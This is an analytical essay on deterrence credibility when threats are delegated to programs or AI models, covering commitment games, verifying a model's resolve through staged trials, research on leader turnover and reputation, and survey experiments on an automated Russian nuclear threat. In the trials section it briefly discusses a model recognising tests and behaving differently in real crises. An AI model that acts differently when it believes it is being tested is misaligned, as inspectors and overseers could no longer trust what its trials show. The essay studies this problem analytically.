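A conditional commitment can be a computer program or a shop's advertisement that it will match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that such commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Two military models instructed to answer every strike with a slightly larger one would have the same problem, and the result would be escalation.

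Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate. The lawyers must know each other's type before they act, so the arrangement would fail if one side replaced its lawyer without telling the other.

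Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game. Even so, Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, voluntary commitments can support every outcome, or joint lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other player punished it. They present this as a result about what is mathematically possible and leave open which commitments are practical. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical objection that players may have to reveal their strategies or their models' source code.

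### A threat that the challenger can read

In the deterrence game, the defender could publish a program that resists every challenge. A challenger that reads the program and believes the program will make the decision expects a payoff of −1 from challenging, so it stays out. This works in the first crisis, when the defender has no record. It also works in the last, where an ordinary defender in the chain store game would yield, because the program doesn't recalculate after a challenge.

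The challenger may suspect, however, that a version other than the one it read will decide. If other versions are resolute one time in twenty, deterrence fails once the chance that one of them decides is above about 0.53. The same limit applies to a defender whose predecessor was certainly committed, so reading the policy is worth about as much as a perfect record, and an update can undermine it in the same way.

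The owner also has a motive to switch versions deliberately. Once challenged, it would rather yield, so it might publish a resolute program and run a softer one. Suppose both players can replace any program they submit with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, and neither randomises over programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only possible outcomes are then the Nash equilibria of the original game, so reading programs adds no new outcomes.

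That leaves mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Deterrence remains possible in the deterrence game, but it is as fragile as deterrence by a delegate with a secret contract. So besides being able to read the threat, the other side needs proof of which version is running, and providing that proof is a separate technical problem.

Exceptions make a policy harder to verify. Suppose the defender's program yields if it finds a proof that the incident was an accident, and otherwise resists. To be sure the defender will resist, the challenger must show that this search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can require a longer proof than the search itself allows, so a challenger with the same search limit might be unable to confirm a genuine threat. A policy of always resisting is much easier to check, but it makes no allowance for accidents.

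Reading can also help the challenger. Suppose the defender's program reads the challenger's program and resists only if resisting would make the challenger stay out. The challenger can then submit a program that always challenges, and the defender's program will yield because resisting wouldn't deter the challenger. A defender that ignores the challenger's program can't lose this way, but if the challenger also ignores the defender's program, the two are in a commitment race.

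Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't settle who wins. Each side can hold the other to 0, the defender by always resisting and the challenger by always challenging. Program equilibria therefore include complete deterrence, complete surrender, and compromises between them. In one compromise, the challenger challenges half the time and the defender yields, so each side averages one half. When both sides can read each other's programs, both can make credible threats, so something else has to determine whose threat prevails.

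### Trials on a copy

A large neural network contains billions of numbers and no line of code that tells it to resist. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. They suggest that language models could play these games with written prompts as the programs. A rival could easily read a prompt, but it only describes what the owner wants, and two versions of a model may interpret it differently.

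Simulation doesn't require anybody to understand the network. A rival, or an inspector whom both sides trust, could run a copy of the model through many staged crises and count how often it yields. Suppose it never yields in 300 independent trials. If it actually yielded in 1% of such crises, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An inspector can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the yielding rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives these limits:

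| Trials, none with yielding | Yielding rate is below, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

With the payoffs used here, the challenger stays out if resistance is more likely than not, so five trials might be enough to deter it. A challenger that could gain 99 times as much as it could lose would need to see the 300 trials.

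A long series is also harder to fake. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which results to disclose. This freedom leaves the sender worse off if the audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run and the sender could benefit from being selective.

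A model that yields half the time will, on average, hold firm in all five trials of a series once in every 32 attempts. An owner that privately ran 100 series would therefore have about a 96% chance of getting at least one perfect result to publish. No realistic number of attempts would get the same model to hold firm 300 times in a row. An owner could still pick easy scenarios for a 300-trial test, so the rival or the inspector should choose them.

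The trials must also be independent. Running a model ten times on each of 30 scenarios gives 300 results, but if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they count as only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the yielding rate is then 9.5%, not 1%.

Even a perfect series of trials shows only how one version behaves under the trial conditions. After any update, including a change of instructions, the inspector has to start again. The trials also don't show whether the owner would override the model.

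The model may also be able to distinguish a trial from a real crisis. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter bad conduct only if the real situation is indistinguishable from a test. In the theory of simulating programs, designers can hide from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so that it can't behave well only when simulated. A staged crisis is harder to disguise, because a real one would come with mutually consistent live intelligence, news reports and messages from officials.

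These doubts add up. Suppose the challenger sees a 20% chance of each of three things: an update has replaced the model since the trials, its instructions have changed, or it behaved differently because it recognised the tests. If these risks are independent, there is about a 51% chance that the trials still apply. If the model would be resolute one time in twenty when they don't apply, its credibility is about 54%, barely enough to deter. If each risk is 25%, credibility falls to 45% and the challenger goes ahead. More trials would hardly help in either case, because the uncertainty is about whether the results apply.

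### Proving strength without exposing weakness

A rival with its own copy of a model can measure the model's average resolve and also search for situations in which it yields. If the model yields in 1% of possible crises, a rival testing situations at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find one where it yields. The rival can then create that situation in reality. If the model reliably yields there, it has no credibility in that crisis, even though it resists 99% of the time overall. The 300-trial calculation assumes that nobody selects the real crisis in this way.

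*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses a similar problem between two countries on the verge of war. The first country offers to divide a disputed territory, and the second can accept or fight. The second country may be weak or strong, and only it knows which. It also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country could make a sneak attack on the weak point, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack without knowing where to strike.

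For example, suppose the whole territory is worth 1, a weak second country would win a war with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong country can then expect 0.5 from war and a weak one 0.2. If the first country thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is below 60%, its best offer is 0.2. A weak country accepts this and a strong one fights, although both sides would prefer a settlement that reflected the second country's strength.

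The strong country could admit inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point. The first country would then offer 0.5 and attack the weak point as well, which would leave the strong country worse off than if it had fought. It therefore keeps its strength secret, and the two countries go to war.

Conditional disclosure can solve this. The strong country reveals its information only if the first country has committed to offering 0.6 and leaving the weak point alone. The first country then keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from war, and the strong country gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that with such commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under punishment, including outcomes that waste nothing.

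They also show how programs could make these commitments, by extending Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability, each program discloses its information and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it does both only if simulations show that the others will too. The unconditional case leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that current systems lack the required transparency and ability to commit.

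If the second country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition. A strong country would gladly offer such proof, and the first country would assume that any country that refused was weak. An inspector who reports only how often an AI model yields comes close to providing this kind of proof. Once some owners allowed these inspections, if another owner refused, rivals would probably suspect that its models yield often.

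Handing over the weights reveals much more. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect this problem when a neural network has no cleanly separated parts, because its owner can't share the part that shows resolve and withhold the rest. A rival also can't forget what it learns, so its promise not to exploit a weakness must hold for as long as the weakness exists.

The owner could end that exposure by retraining the model to remove the weakness. It would lose nothing by doing so after a one-off settlement. The choice would be harder if the owner relied on the model for continuing deterrence, because its rival would not have inspected the retrained model.

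## The historical record when national leaders change

When a rival changes its president or prime minister, a state must decide how much of the predecessor's record still applies, usually without a chance to assess the new leader before the next crisis. It would face much the same problem after an update to a rival's AI model. Changes of national leader are therefore the closest historical evidence of what happens to a reputation when someone new takes over the decisions. But political scientists still disagree about whether governments judge one another by past conduct at all.

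### Whether governments look at the past

Schelling's view that a reputation for resolve is worth fighting over was accepted for its logic before there was much evidence for it. Jonathan Mercer challenged it in 1996, arguing from psychology that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. A government that wins a concession will therefore conclude that its rival was in a difficult position, not that the rival is weak. On this theory, a state can earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

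In a 2005 study, Daryl Press examined how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. They looked instead at military power and at how much the opponent had at stake.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to the sceptics in 2015 that it is a mistake to treat reputation and interests as competing explanations, because a government learns about a rival's interests partly from the rival's past actions. Once officials have decided that a rival cares little about an issue, they may repeat that conclusion without mentioning the incident behind it. Argentina's leaders, for example, were confident that Britain would not fight when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Their foreign minister had concluded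 this from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation mattered.

The deterrence game also suggests that crises are poor evidence of whether reputation matters. A challenger goes ahead only if it estimates the defender's credibility at one half or less, so in the crises that happen, challengers doubt the defender's resolve whether its record is good or bad. A good record helps by deterring challenges, which then never become crises. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) counts such selection effects among the main obstacles to research on reputation. Another obstacle is that nobody can observe beliefs directly, and leaders have reasons to misreport theirs.

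Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore counted challenges. They used a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to war, and recorded for each pair of countries in each year whether one had started a dispute with the other. In their coding, a country earned a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force, and a good one by fighting and winning. Either reputation counted in full the next year, lost a tenth of its weight each year after that, and disappeared after a decade. Their estimates allow for power, distance, alliances, type of government and the number of recent disputes:

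| Comparison | Chance that the country faces a new challenge |
| --- | --- |
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not in ten years (new challenges over territory only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

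The first figure was more than two and a half times before they allowed for recent disputes, so part of the apparent effect came from some countries being involved in many disputes. The effect also appears when they compare the same pair of countries at different times, so permanent differences between countries can't explain it, though temporary ones could. A government with an empty treasury might yield this year and attract a challenge next year even if nobody consulted its record. A victory is also ambiguous, because it can show strength as well as resolve.

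Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the effect was not statistically significant. This suggests that a reputation has limits on how far it spreads, which fits Dafoe and colleagues' definition of a reputation for resolve as a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes.

In an exchange in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked why leaders would care so much about reputation if it explained so little. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, the sceptic, replied with the case of Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein considered how the United States had acted in earlier conflicts and believed that it would attack, but he resisted anyway. His case shows that credibility isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that the past is irrelevant. In the deterrence game, a challenger who is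 certain to face a fight is deterred only because the challenger would rather stay out than fight.

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler review the newer books and see an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. They add that scholars still can't fully explain how observers draw their conclusions, and that they know little about the observers' psychology. So nobody can say from this literature which features of a new AI model a foreign government would notice.

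### Whether a new leader starts with a clean slate

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared countries where the leader who had yielded was still in office with countries where that leader had left. If the bad reputation belonged to the leader, it should have had less effect after the leader left. They found no statistically significant difference. They could have missed a small one, but a change of leader evidently didn't erase the country's reputation for yielding.

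Danielle Lupton gives more weight to individuals. In a 2018 article, summarised in Women Also Know Stuff's *Danielle Lupton, Ph.D*, she compares leaders with states by estimating how long a target stays free of new challenges. Leaders who had responded more violently or severely to a provocation went significantly longer before the same foreign leader started another dispute with them. States that responded more severely also benefited, but less consistently. Lupton concludes that both leaders and states may acquire reputations, but warns that the findings depend on how researchers measure resolve.

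The two studies address somewhat different questions. Lupton follows pairs of leaders who face each other repeatedly, where a personal reputation is most likely to show. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mostly measure what happens after a concession, and count challenges from any country. A country's bad record could therefore outlast the leader responsible for it, while individual leaders also earn some credibility of their own.

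Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) uses survey experiments and archives to argue that leaders acquire personal reputations through what they say and do, and that those who fail to live up to resolute statements suffer for it. In her historical cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assessed Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy differently although both led the United States. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, explain that in her theory a state's existing reputation also affects how rivals see a new leader, most strongly at the start of the leader's tenure. The leader's own statements and actions count most then too, because rivals know little else about the leader, and the opinions they form are hard to change.

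The roundtable's reviewers question this account. Brian Blankenship argues that the meaning of a statement depends on the situation in which a leader makes it, so it's hard to separate the effects of past conduct from those of context. Kathleen Powers adds that adversaries may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Jennifer Spindel wonders whether leaders begin building a reputation before they take office. Joe Biden, for instance, became president after a long career in Congress, so other governments may have learned less from his first statements in office than from Kennedy's.

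### The turnover trap

If rivals attach part of a reputation to the leader, each change of leader creates uncertainty. Wolford (2007), in *The Turnover Trap*, analyses the consequences in a formal model. In the model, successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, and only the leader knows their own resolve. A leader's chance of losing office depends on how they bargain and how any conflict ends. Wolford takes the results as further support for treating leaders, not states, as the basic units of international relations.

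Game Theory 101's *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure* explains that foreign governments have had less time to gather intelligence about a newer leader. A rival therefore gains by making demands and seeing how the leader responds, since a weak leader might concede a good deal. The new leader knows this and has a reason to act tough, even if he or she would prefer to avoid a fight, because giving way would invite larger demands later. Amanda Licht, who has studied the problem with Wolford, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* that this is a trap because neither leader wants a real conflict, but both act in ways that risk one.

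A simplified example, which isn't Wolford's own model, shows how the two incentives combine. A rival demands part of something the leader holds, worth 1 in total. If the leader refuses, they fight, and the rival gets nothing. Each leader has a breaking point, the largest demand he or she would accept to avoid a fight, which equals what the leader would lose by fighting. The rival knows only that a new leader's breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two meet just once, the rival does best to demand 0.5, and the leader fights half the time.

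Now suppose they will meet twice, and both value the second crisis at 80% of the first. In equilibrium, the rival first demands only 0.35. It then demands 0.58 if the leader accepts, or 0.29 if the leader fights. A leader with a breaking point of 0.5 therefore fights over the first demand, even though accepting it would have been better for the leader in that crisis. The rival anticipates this and lowers its first demand, but the chance of a fight in the first crisis still rises from 50% to 58%. The chance falls to 29% in the second crisis because the rival has learned something about the leader.

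| Who decides | Chance of a fight, first crisis | Chance of a fight, second crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leader in both crises | 58% | 29% |
| A different leader in each, as everyone expects | 50% | 50% |
| Any leader whose breaking point is known | 0% | 0% |

The second row assumes that a leader doesn't care about the successor's crises and that the successor's breaking point is unrelated to the predecessor's. Under these assumptions, nobody has a reason to fight for a reputation, and the rival never learns anything useful.

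In the turnover trap, fights are most likely at the start of a leader's tenure and become rarer as the rival learns. The timing is reversed in Kreps and Wilson's model, where an ordinary defender deters challengers at the beginning and faces them near the end, when it has little left to protect. The patterns differ partly because Kreps and Wilson's challengers can only challenge or stay out, whereas a rival that can adjust its demand will usually find some demand worth the risk. Historical data on leaders' time in office can show which pattern is more common.

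### Which successors get tested

Wolford and Cathy Xuanxuan Wu had already linked turnover to this information problem. In *Same as the Old Boss?* (2021), they and Licht asked which changes of leader are most dangerous. They reasoned that a trap requires both serious doubt about the new leader's resolve and an expectation that the leader will still be in office for later disputes. Whether both conditions hold depends on the political system and on whether the new leader relies on the same supporting coalition as the predecessor.

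They examined strategic rivals, countries that regard each other as threatening competitors, from 1918 to 2007. In two of the four groups they distinguish, disputes became less likely to escalate the longer the leader had been in office:

| New leader | What a rival can expect | Escalation declines over tenure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic, same coalition | Much the same policy as before | No |
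| Democratic, different coalition | Unknown resolve and a secure term | Yes |
| Autocratic, same coalition | Unknown resolve and a fairly secure hold on power | Yes |
| Autocratic, different coalition | A struggle for power at home, possibly a short tenure | No |

Licht explains in Binghamton University's account that a democratic leader from the predecessor's party has to serve the same supporters, so rivals can expect similar decisions. An autocrat who inherits a regime is much freer to act as he likes. The paper's example is Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000. Foreigners first saw him as a mild, Western-educated doctor, but he later proved willing to go to war. After a violent overthrow, by contrast, a rival may see little point in testing a ruler who could soon be gone.

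Some of the decline might come from survivorship. If leaders who enter losing conflicts early tend to lose office, those who remain will look more peaceful even if their rivals have learned nothing. It's harder to see why this would affect only the two groups the theory identifies, so the pattern is reasonable evidence for the trap, but only for a fairly narrow version in which many changes of leader don't create this danger.

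The direction of change may matter as well. Since the Second World War, new leaders of democracies with rivals have faced a risk of being targeted in a militarised dispute that started high and then declined, but only if they were further to the right than their predecessors. One explanation is that a rival that expects a more hawkish leader would rather have the confrontation early, while the leader is inexperienced, whereas a rival that expects a more conciliatory leader has more to lose by starting a dispute.

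### When turnover works differently

New leaders may also fight for reasons unrelated to their reputation abroad. *Leadership transition, ally restraints, and target state resistance* (2025) examines disputes between 1920 and 2014 in which a challenger confronted a state that had allies. Targets that changed leader in the year of the dispute were more likely to respond with force, as were targets whose leader had come to power through a coup or foreign intervention. The paper's explanation is that a leader with a weak hold on power can rally the public by standing up to a foreign threat.

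The study also models which states get challenged, and finds that challengers were more likely to act against states with a change of leader, which supports the idea that rivals pay attention to turnover. But the change and the challenge only had to fall in the same year, so the leader who resisted was sometimes the old one, perhaps taking a risk abroad in the hope that a success would keep them in office. An important ally usually made resistance more likely, but made it less likely in a year of transition. The study suggests this is because an insecure leader can't risk losing the ally's support.

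*Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) uses evidence from ancient China and proposes that new leaders face domestic constraints early on, however strong they are in absolute terms. On this theory, turnover can affect international conflict even when rivals do not doubt the new leader's resolve.

Robert Schub argues that the prospect of a new leader can even prevent a war. As The World describes his reasoning, peace can be expensive because a state may have to keep spending on its military to deter a hostile neighbour. If it expects to do so forever, fighting now might seem cheaper. But if the neighbour's leader may soon be gone, waiting becomes more attractive.

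Suppose war costs a state 10 whenever it happens and removes the need for further deterrence. If the present leader stays, peace costs 3 this year and 9 in later years, a total of 12, so the state prefers war. Now suppose a new leader will take over next year, and the later cost of peace is equally likely to be 3 or 15. The average is still 9, but if the cost turns out to be 15, the state can go to war then at a cost of 10 instead. Waiting therefore costs 3 now plus an average of 6.5 later, or 9.5 in total, which is less than the cost of war. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* likewise notes that Schub's result doesn't require the expected cost of peace to fall.

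Schub tested this with data on rivals' military spending, leader turnover and decisions to start wars. When an adversary spent heavily on its military, a state was about 2 percentage points less likely to go to war with it in a given year if the adversary had changed leader twice in the past ten years than if it had kept the same leader. When the adversary spent little, turnover made no measurable difference. For a pair of rivals with a 3% yearly risk of war, a reduction to 1% would lower the risk over ten years from about 26% to 10%.

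This is consistent with the turnover trap, because Schub studies what rivals do while they expect a change of leader and the trap concerns what they do after it. A rival could hold back somewhat before a country's election and test the country more afterwards.

Studies of how long rivalries last disagree about what has to change before an adversary revises its view of a state. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) treats shifts in the coalition behind the leader as a fundamental reason rivalries end. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that earlier work confused new leaders and coalitions with deeper reforms, and that only a change in the institutions that govern a state should end a rivalry. If the later paper is right, adversaries put limited trust in a leader's preferences when nothing holds the next leader to them.

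### From leaders to models

No government is known to have replaced an AI model between two crises with the same rival, so applying these findings to models is an inference. The closest parallel is between a leader's coalition and the materials that go into a model. A successor built from the same base model and given the same written policy resembles a democratic leader from the predecessor's party, so a rival would expect much the same decisions and learn less from testing it. A model from a new supplier, with new instructions, is more like a leader from a different party.

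The autocratic heirs in *Same as the Old Boss?* show where this comparison could fail. They inherited their predecessors' supporters too, but rivals still didn't know what they would do because little constrained them. Similarly, a rival may learn little from a common base model if the owner can privately rewrite the instructions. The rival would learn more from a published policy if abandoning it would anger the owner's public. That public would then constrain the owner much as voters constrain a party's old and new leaders, who both have to satisfy them.

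Findings that depend on a leader's need to stay in power probably don't apply to the model itself, which doesn't face coups or elections. The officials who installed it, however, might want an early success to justify their decision. The model also may not fight to build a reputation, as a new leader would, unless it gives weight to later crises.

AI models are also updated far more often than leaders change. Escalation becomes less likely only after years of dealing with the same person. A state that installed a new version every three months would go through 40 versions in the ten years that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allow for a reputation to fade. Unless each version closely resembled the last, its rival might never get past the early period, when escalation is more likely. In the two-crisis example, the chance of a fight averages about 44% with one lasting leader and stays at 50% if the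 decision-maker changes each time. The difference is modest because frequent replacement also removes the incentive to fight for a reputation. A lasting decision-maker would have a larger advantage over a longer series of crises, because the rival would keep learning.

An announced update might also affect when rivals act. By Schub's reasoning, a state that finds it burdensome to deter a resolute model could bear that burden for a few more months if the next version might be easier to live with. A challenger that wants a concession could wait for the same reason, so the current model's resolve might only postpone the challenge. In the earlier calculation with a known update date, however, challengers came just before the update, because an ordinary model had little reason left to protect its record. Rivals should therefore wait if they think the current model is resolute, and act before the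 update if they suspect it is bluffing.

Owners choose their models more deliberately than countries choose their leaders. Voters have many concerns besides foreign reputation, and coup plotters are not trying to improve deterrence. An owner can pick a successor for being firmer or softer, which is closer to the deliberate replacement that Kartik and colleagues analyse. If hawkish newcomers attract early challenges, advertising a new model as tougher could provoke the challenge the owner hoped to avoid. The owner can also reinstall the old model if the new one does badly, whereas few leaders return to office after a failed successor.

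The greatest difference may be that an owner can test a model in hundreds of staged crises before deploying it, whereas rivals must guess a new leader's resolve from a career in politics or the army. If the rival saw the results and believed them, most of the uncertainty behind the turnover trap would disappear. In the two-crisis example, a model with a known breaking point of 0.9 would face demands of 0.9 both times, rather than the 0.35 and then 0.58 it would face from an uncertain rival. A model with a known breaking point of 0.1 would face demands of only 0.1. Owners of firm models therefore have the most to gain from publishing their tests, and owners of soft models have a reason to keep replacing them before rivals learn they are soft.

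## Survey experiments on leaders, states and automated threats

Historical data can't show how a rival would have judged the same state if its leader had stayed in office. A survey experiment can, because researchers randomly assign people to versions of a crisis that differ in chosen details. But respondents spend only a few minutes on the crisis and lose nothing if they misjudge it.

### How much of a record survives a new leader

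Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, asked Americans to predict whether a country would back down. In August 2014, 1,804 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied four details:

- whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two crises with B
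- whether A's current leader or the previous one had been in office then
- whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy
- which country was stronger, if either

In February 2015, another 3,177 people read a much more detailed story about a US-Iran confrontation, based on a war game at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The story included a bombing at an Iranian nuclear site, a retaliatory attack that killed Americans, and an American blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

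The table gives the effect of a firm record, which is how much higher respondents rated the chance that the country would stand firm if it had stood firm before instead of backing down.

| Effect of a firm record, in percentage points | Countries A and B | Iran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 45 | 34 |
| The leader has changed since | 35 | 30 |
| The same leader is still in office | 54 | 37 |
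| Extra effect of having the same leader, if the leader has little control | 16 | 5 |
| Extra effect of having the same leader, if the leader has complete control | 24 | 11 |

The second and third rows are based partly on regression results converted into percentages. The article's text gives 38 points for Iran under a new leader, but that can't be right if the average is 34 and the effect is larger under the same leader, so 38 is probably the figure for the same leader.

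About two thirds of the record's effect remained after a change of leader in the abstract dispute, and about four fifths remained in the Iranian one. The balance of power did not change how much the record mattered.

Renshon and colleagues expected observers to attribute a record to whoever makes the decisions, and the last two rows support this. But even a leader with very little control had some personal reputation. An AI model that only advises officials might acquire a reputation too, if rivals knew the government used it.

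A leader with complete control is the closest case to a model that decides alone. With such a leader in the abstract dispute, the effect of a firm record was 51 points if the leader had stayed and 28 if the leader had changed. This could mean that respondents put inheritance at 28/51, or about 0.55, barely above the 0.53 needed for deterrence in the earlier example of an announced update. If each of four updates preserved the same share, the effect would fall from 51 points to about 5. But nobody has tested a series of changes, and respondents may not treat a new model like a new president.

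It is a little surprising that so much survived, because in the formal model behind the experiment, observers learn nothing about an independently chosen successor from the record of a leader who had full control. Respondents may have assumed that successive leaders of a country resemble each other, or that no leader has complete control. Renshon and colleagues suggest that leaders' preferences may be correlated if they come from the same schools or cultural group, and leave varying this to later work. With AI, the similarity between successive models is probably the most important thing to vary, because an owner can choose a successor that closely resembles the old model or one that doesn't.

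Details in a scenario can also change respondents' other assumptions. People who read that Country A had stood firm rated it about 1.6 points more autocratic on a scale from −10 to 10. Renshon and colleagues consider this difference far too small to explain a 45-point effect. In the Iranian scenario, it shrank to about 0.5 points.

### What else observers consider

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a crisis at once to estimate the effect of each. They call ordinary citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists". According to Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, the American respondents judged resolve mainly by a country's capabilities, its stakes, its costly signals and its conduct in past crises. Their answers varied little with education or foreign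 policy views. Past conduct is therefore one of several clues, and observers can still judge a state whose AI model has just changed by its capabilities and stakes.

Past conduct also matters when people judge a new leader. In a survey experiment described in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter of Lupton's book, the state's reputation and its interest in the disputed issue were the only contextual factors that had a consistent influence.

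Other experiments suggest that judgments of resolve depend on both the observer and the actor being judged. According to the review by Chubb and colleagues, people in four countries thought autocracies much more likely than democracies to carry out threats, and groups tended to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did. The effect of costly signals on Israeli elites depended partly on the elites' attitudes to military force.

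Most of these experiments use unnamed countries, so they leave out people's feelings about real ones. Chubb and colleagues analysed a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries near China, each asked about a crisis between their own country and China. Respondents who disliked China thought it more resolute, and their feelings about China predicted how resolute they thought it was about as well as their estimates of its power did. The survey was not an experiment, so it's also possible that people dislike China because they expect it to use force. Still, foreign opinion of an AI model's resolve may depend partly on opinion of the country that deploys it, which updating the model wouldn't change.

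### An automated nuclear threat over Estonia

None of the studies above involves a machine. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, as the theory of tying hands predicts. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three studies in Britain.

In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, AI systems would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

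Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should help cross the line.

The first study surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, and the second surveyed about 1,060 in February 2024. Each person in these two studies read one version of the threat. The third study surveyed 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Because this sample was small, every MP read both versions, in random order.

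| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

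In the first study, strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. But 42% to 47% of respondents still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

They had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. In the first study it had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Russia already pushed opinion close to its limits. They didn't ask the MPs about these outcomes.

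An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compares these explicit threats with an ambiguous one that didn't mention nuclear weapons outright. Both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the ambiguous one. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated threat did make the public see Russia as more threatening and favour more military spending. Much of this backlash probably comes from making an explicit nuclear threat at all, since automating it made little further difference.

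The evidence is "somewhat inconsistent", as Schwartz and Horowitz say. The public believed the automated threat more but reliably gave way to it in only one of two studies, while the MPs gave way to it without believing it more. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters because an automated threat was unprecedented. Reading both versions may also have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this kind of design.

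The MPs' answers also don't fit the simple theory of deterrence well. By the earlier formula, a 39% risk should deter anyone who thinks a nuclear strike would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a successful intervention would be good. Nearly everyone must think so, yet some MPs still supported crossing the line. They may not have meant 39% literally, or they may have felt bound by the alliance whatever the risk. How credible people find a threat therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they will give in to it.

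### What respondents knew about the machine

In every version, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the launch system was switched on. This design was sensible for a first test because it compares two strong threats without raising doubts about whether the machine exists. But it removes most of the credibility problem that an AI model's owner faces. No version varied whether the system had been updated, whether Putin could override it or how it had acted in an earlier crisis.

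If a respondent thought the system was equally likely to be on or off, and treated a threat made with the system off as if Putin were deciding, the 12.3-point gain would shrink to about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a threat to gain some credibility even when rivals only half believe the claim that it is automated, and suggest that a state could support this claim by demonstrating the system. If the state later updated the system, rivals would have to decide whether the demonstration still applied to the new version.

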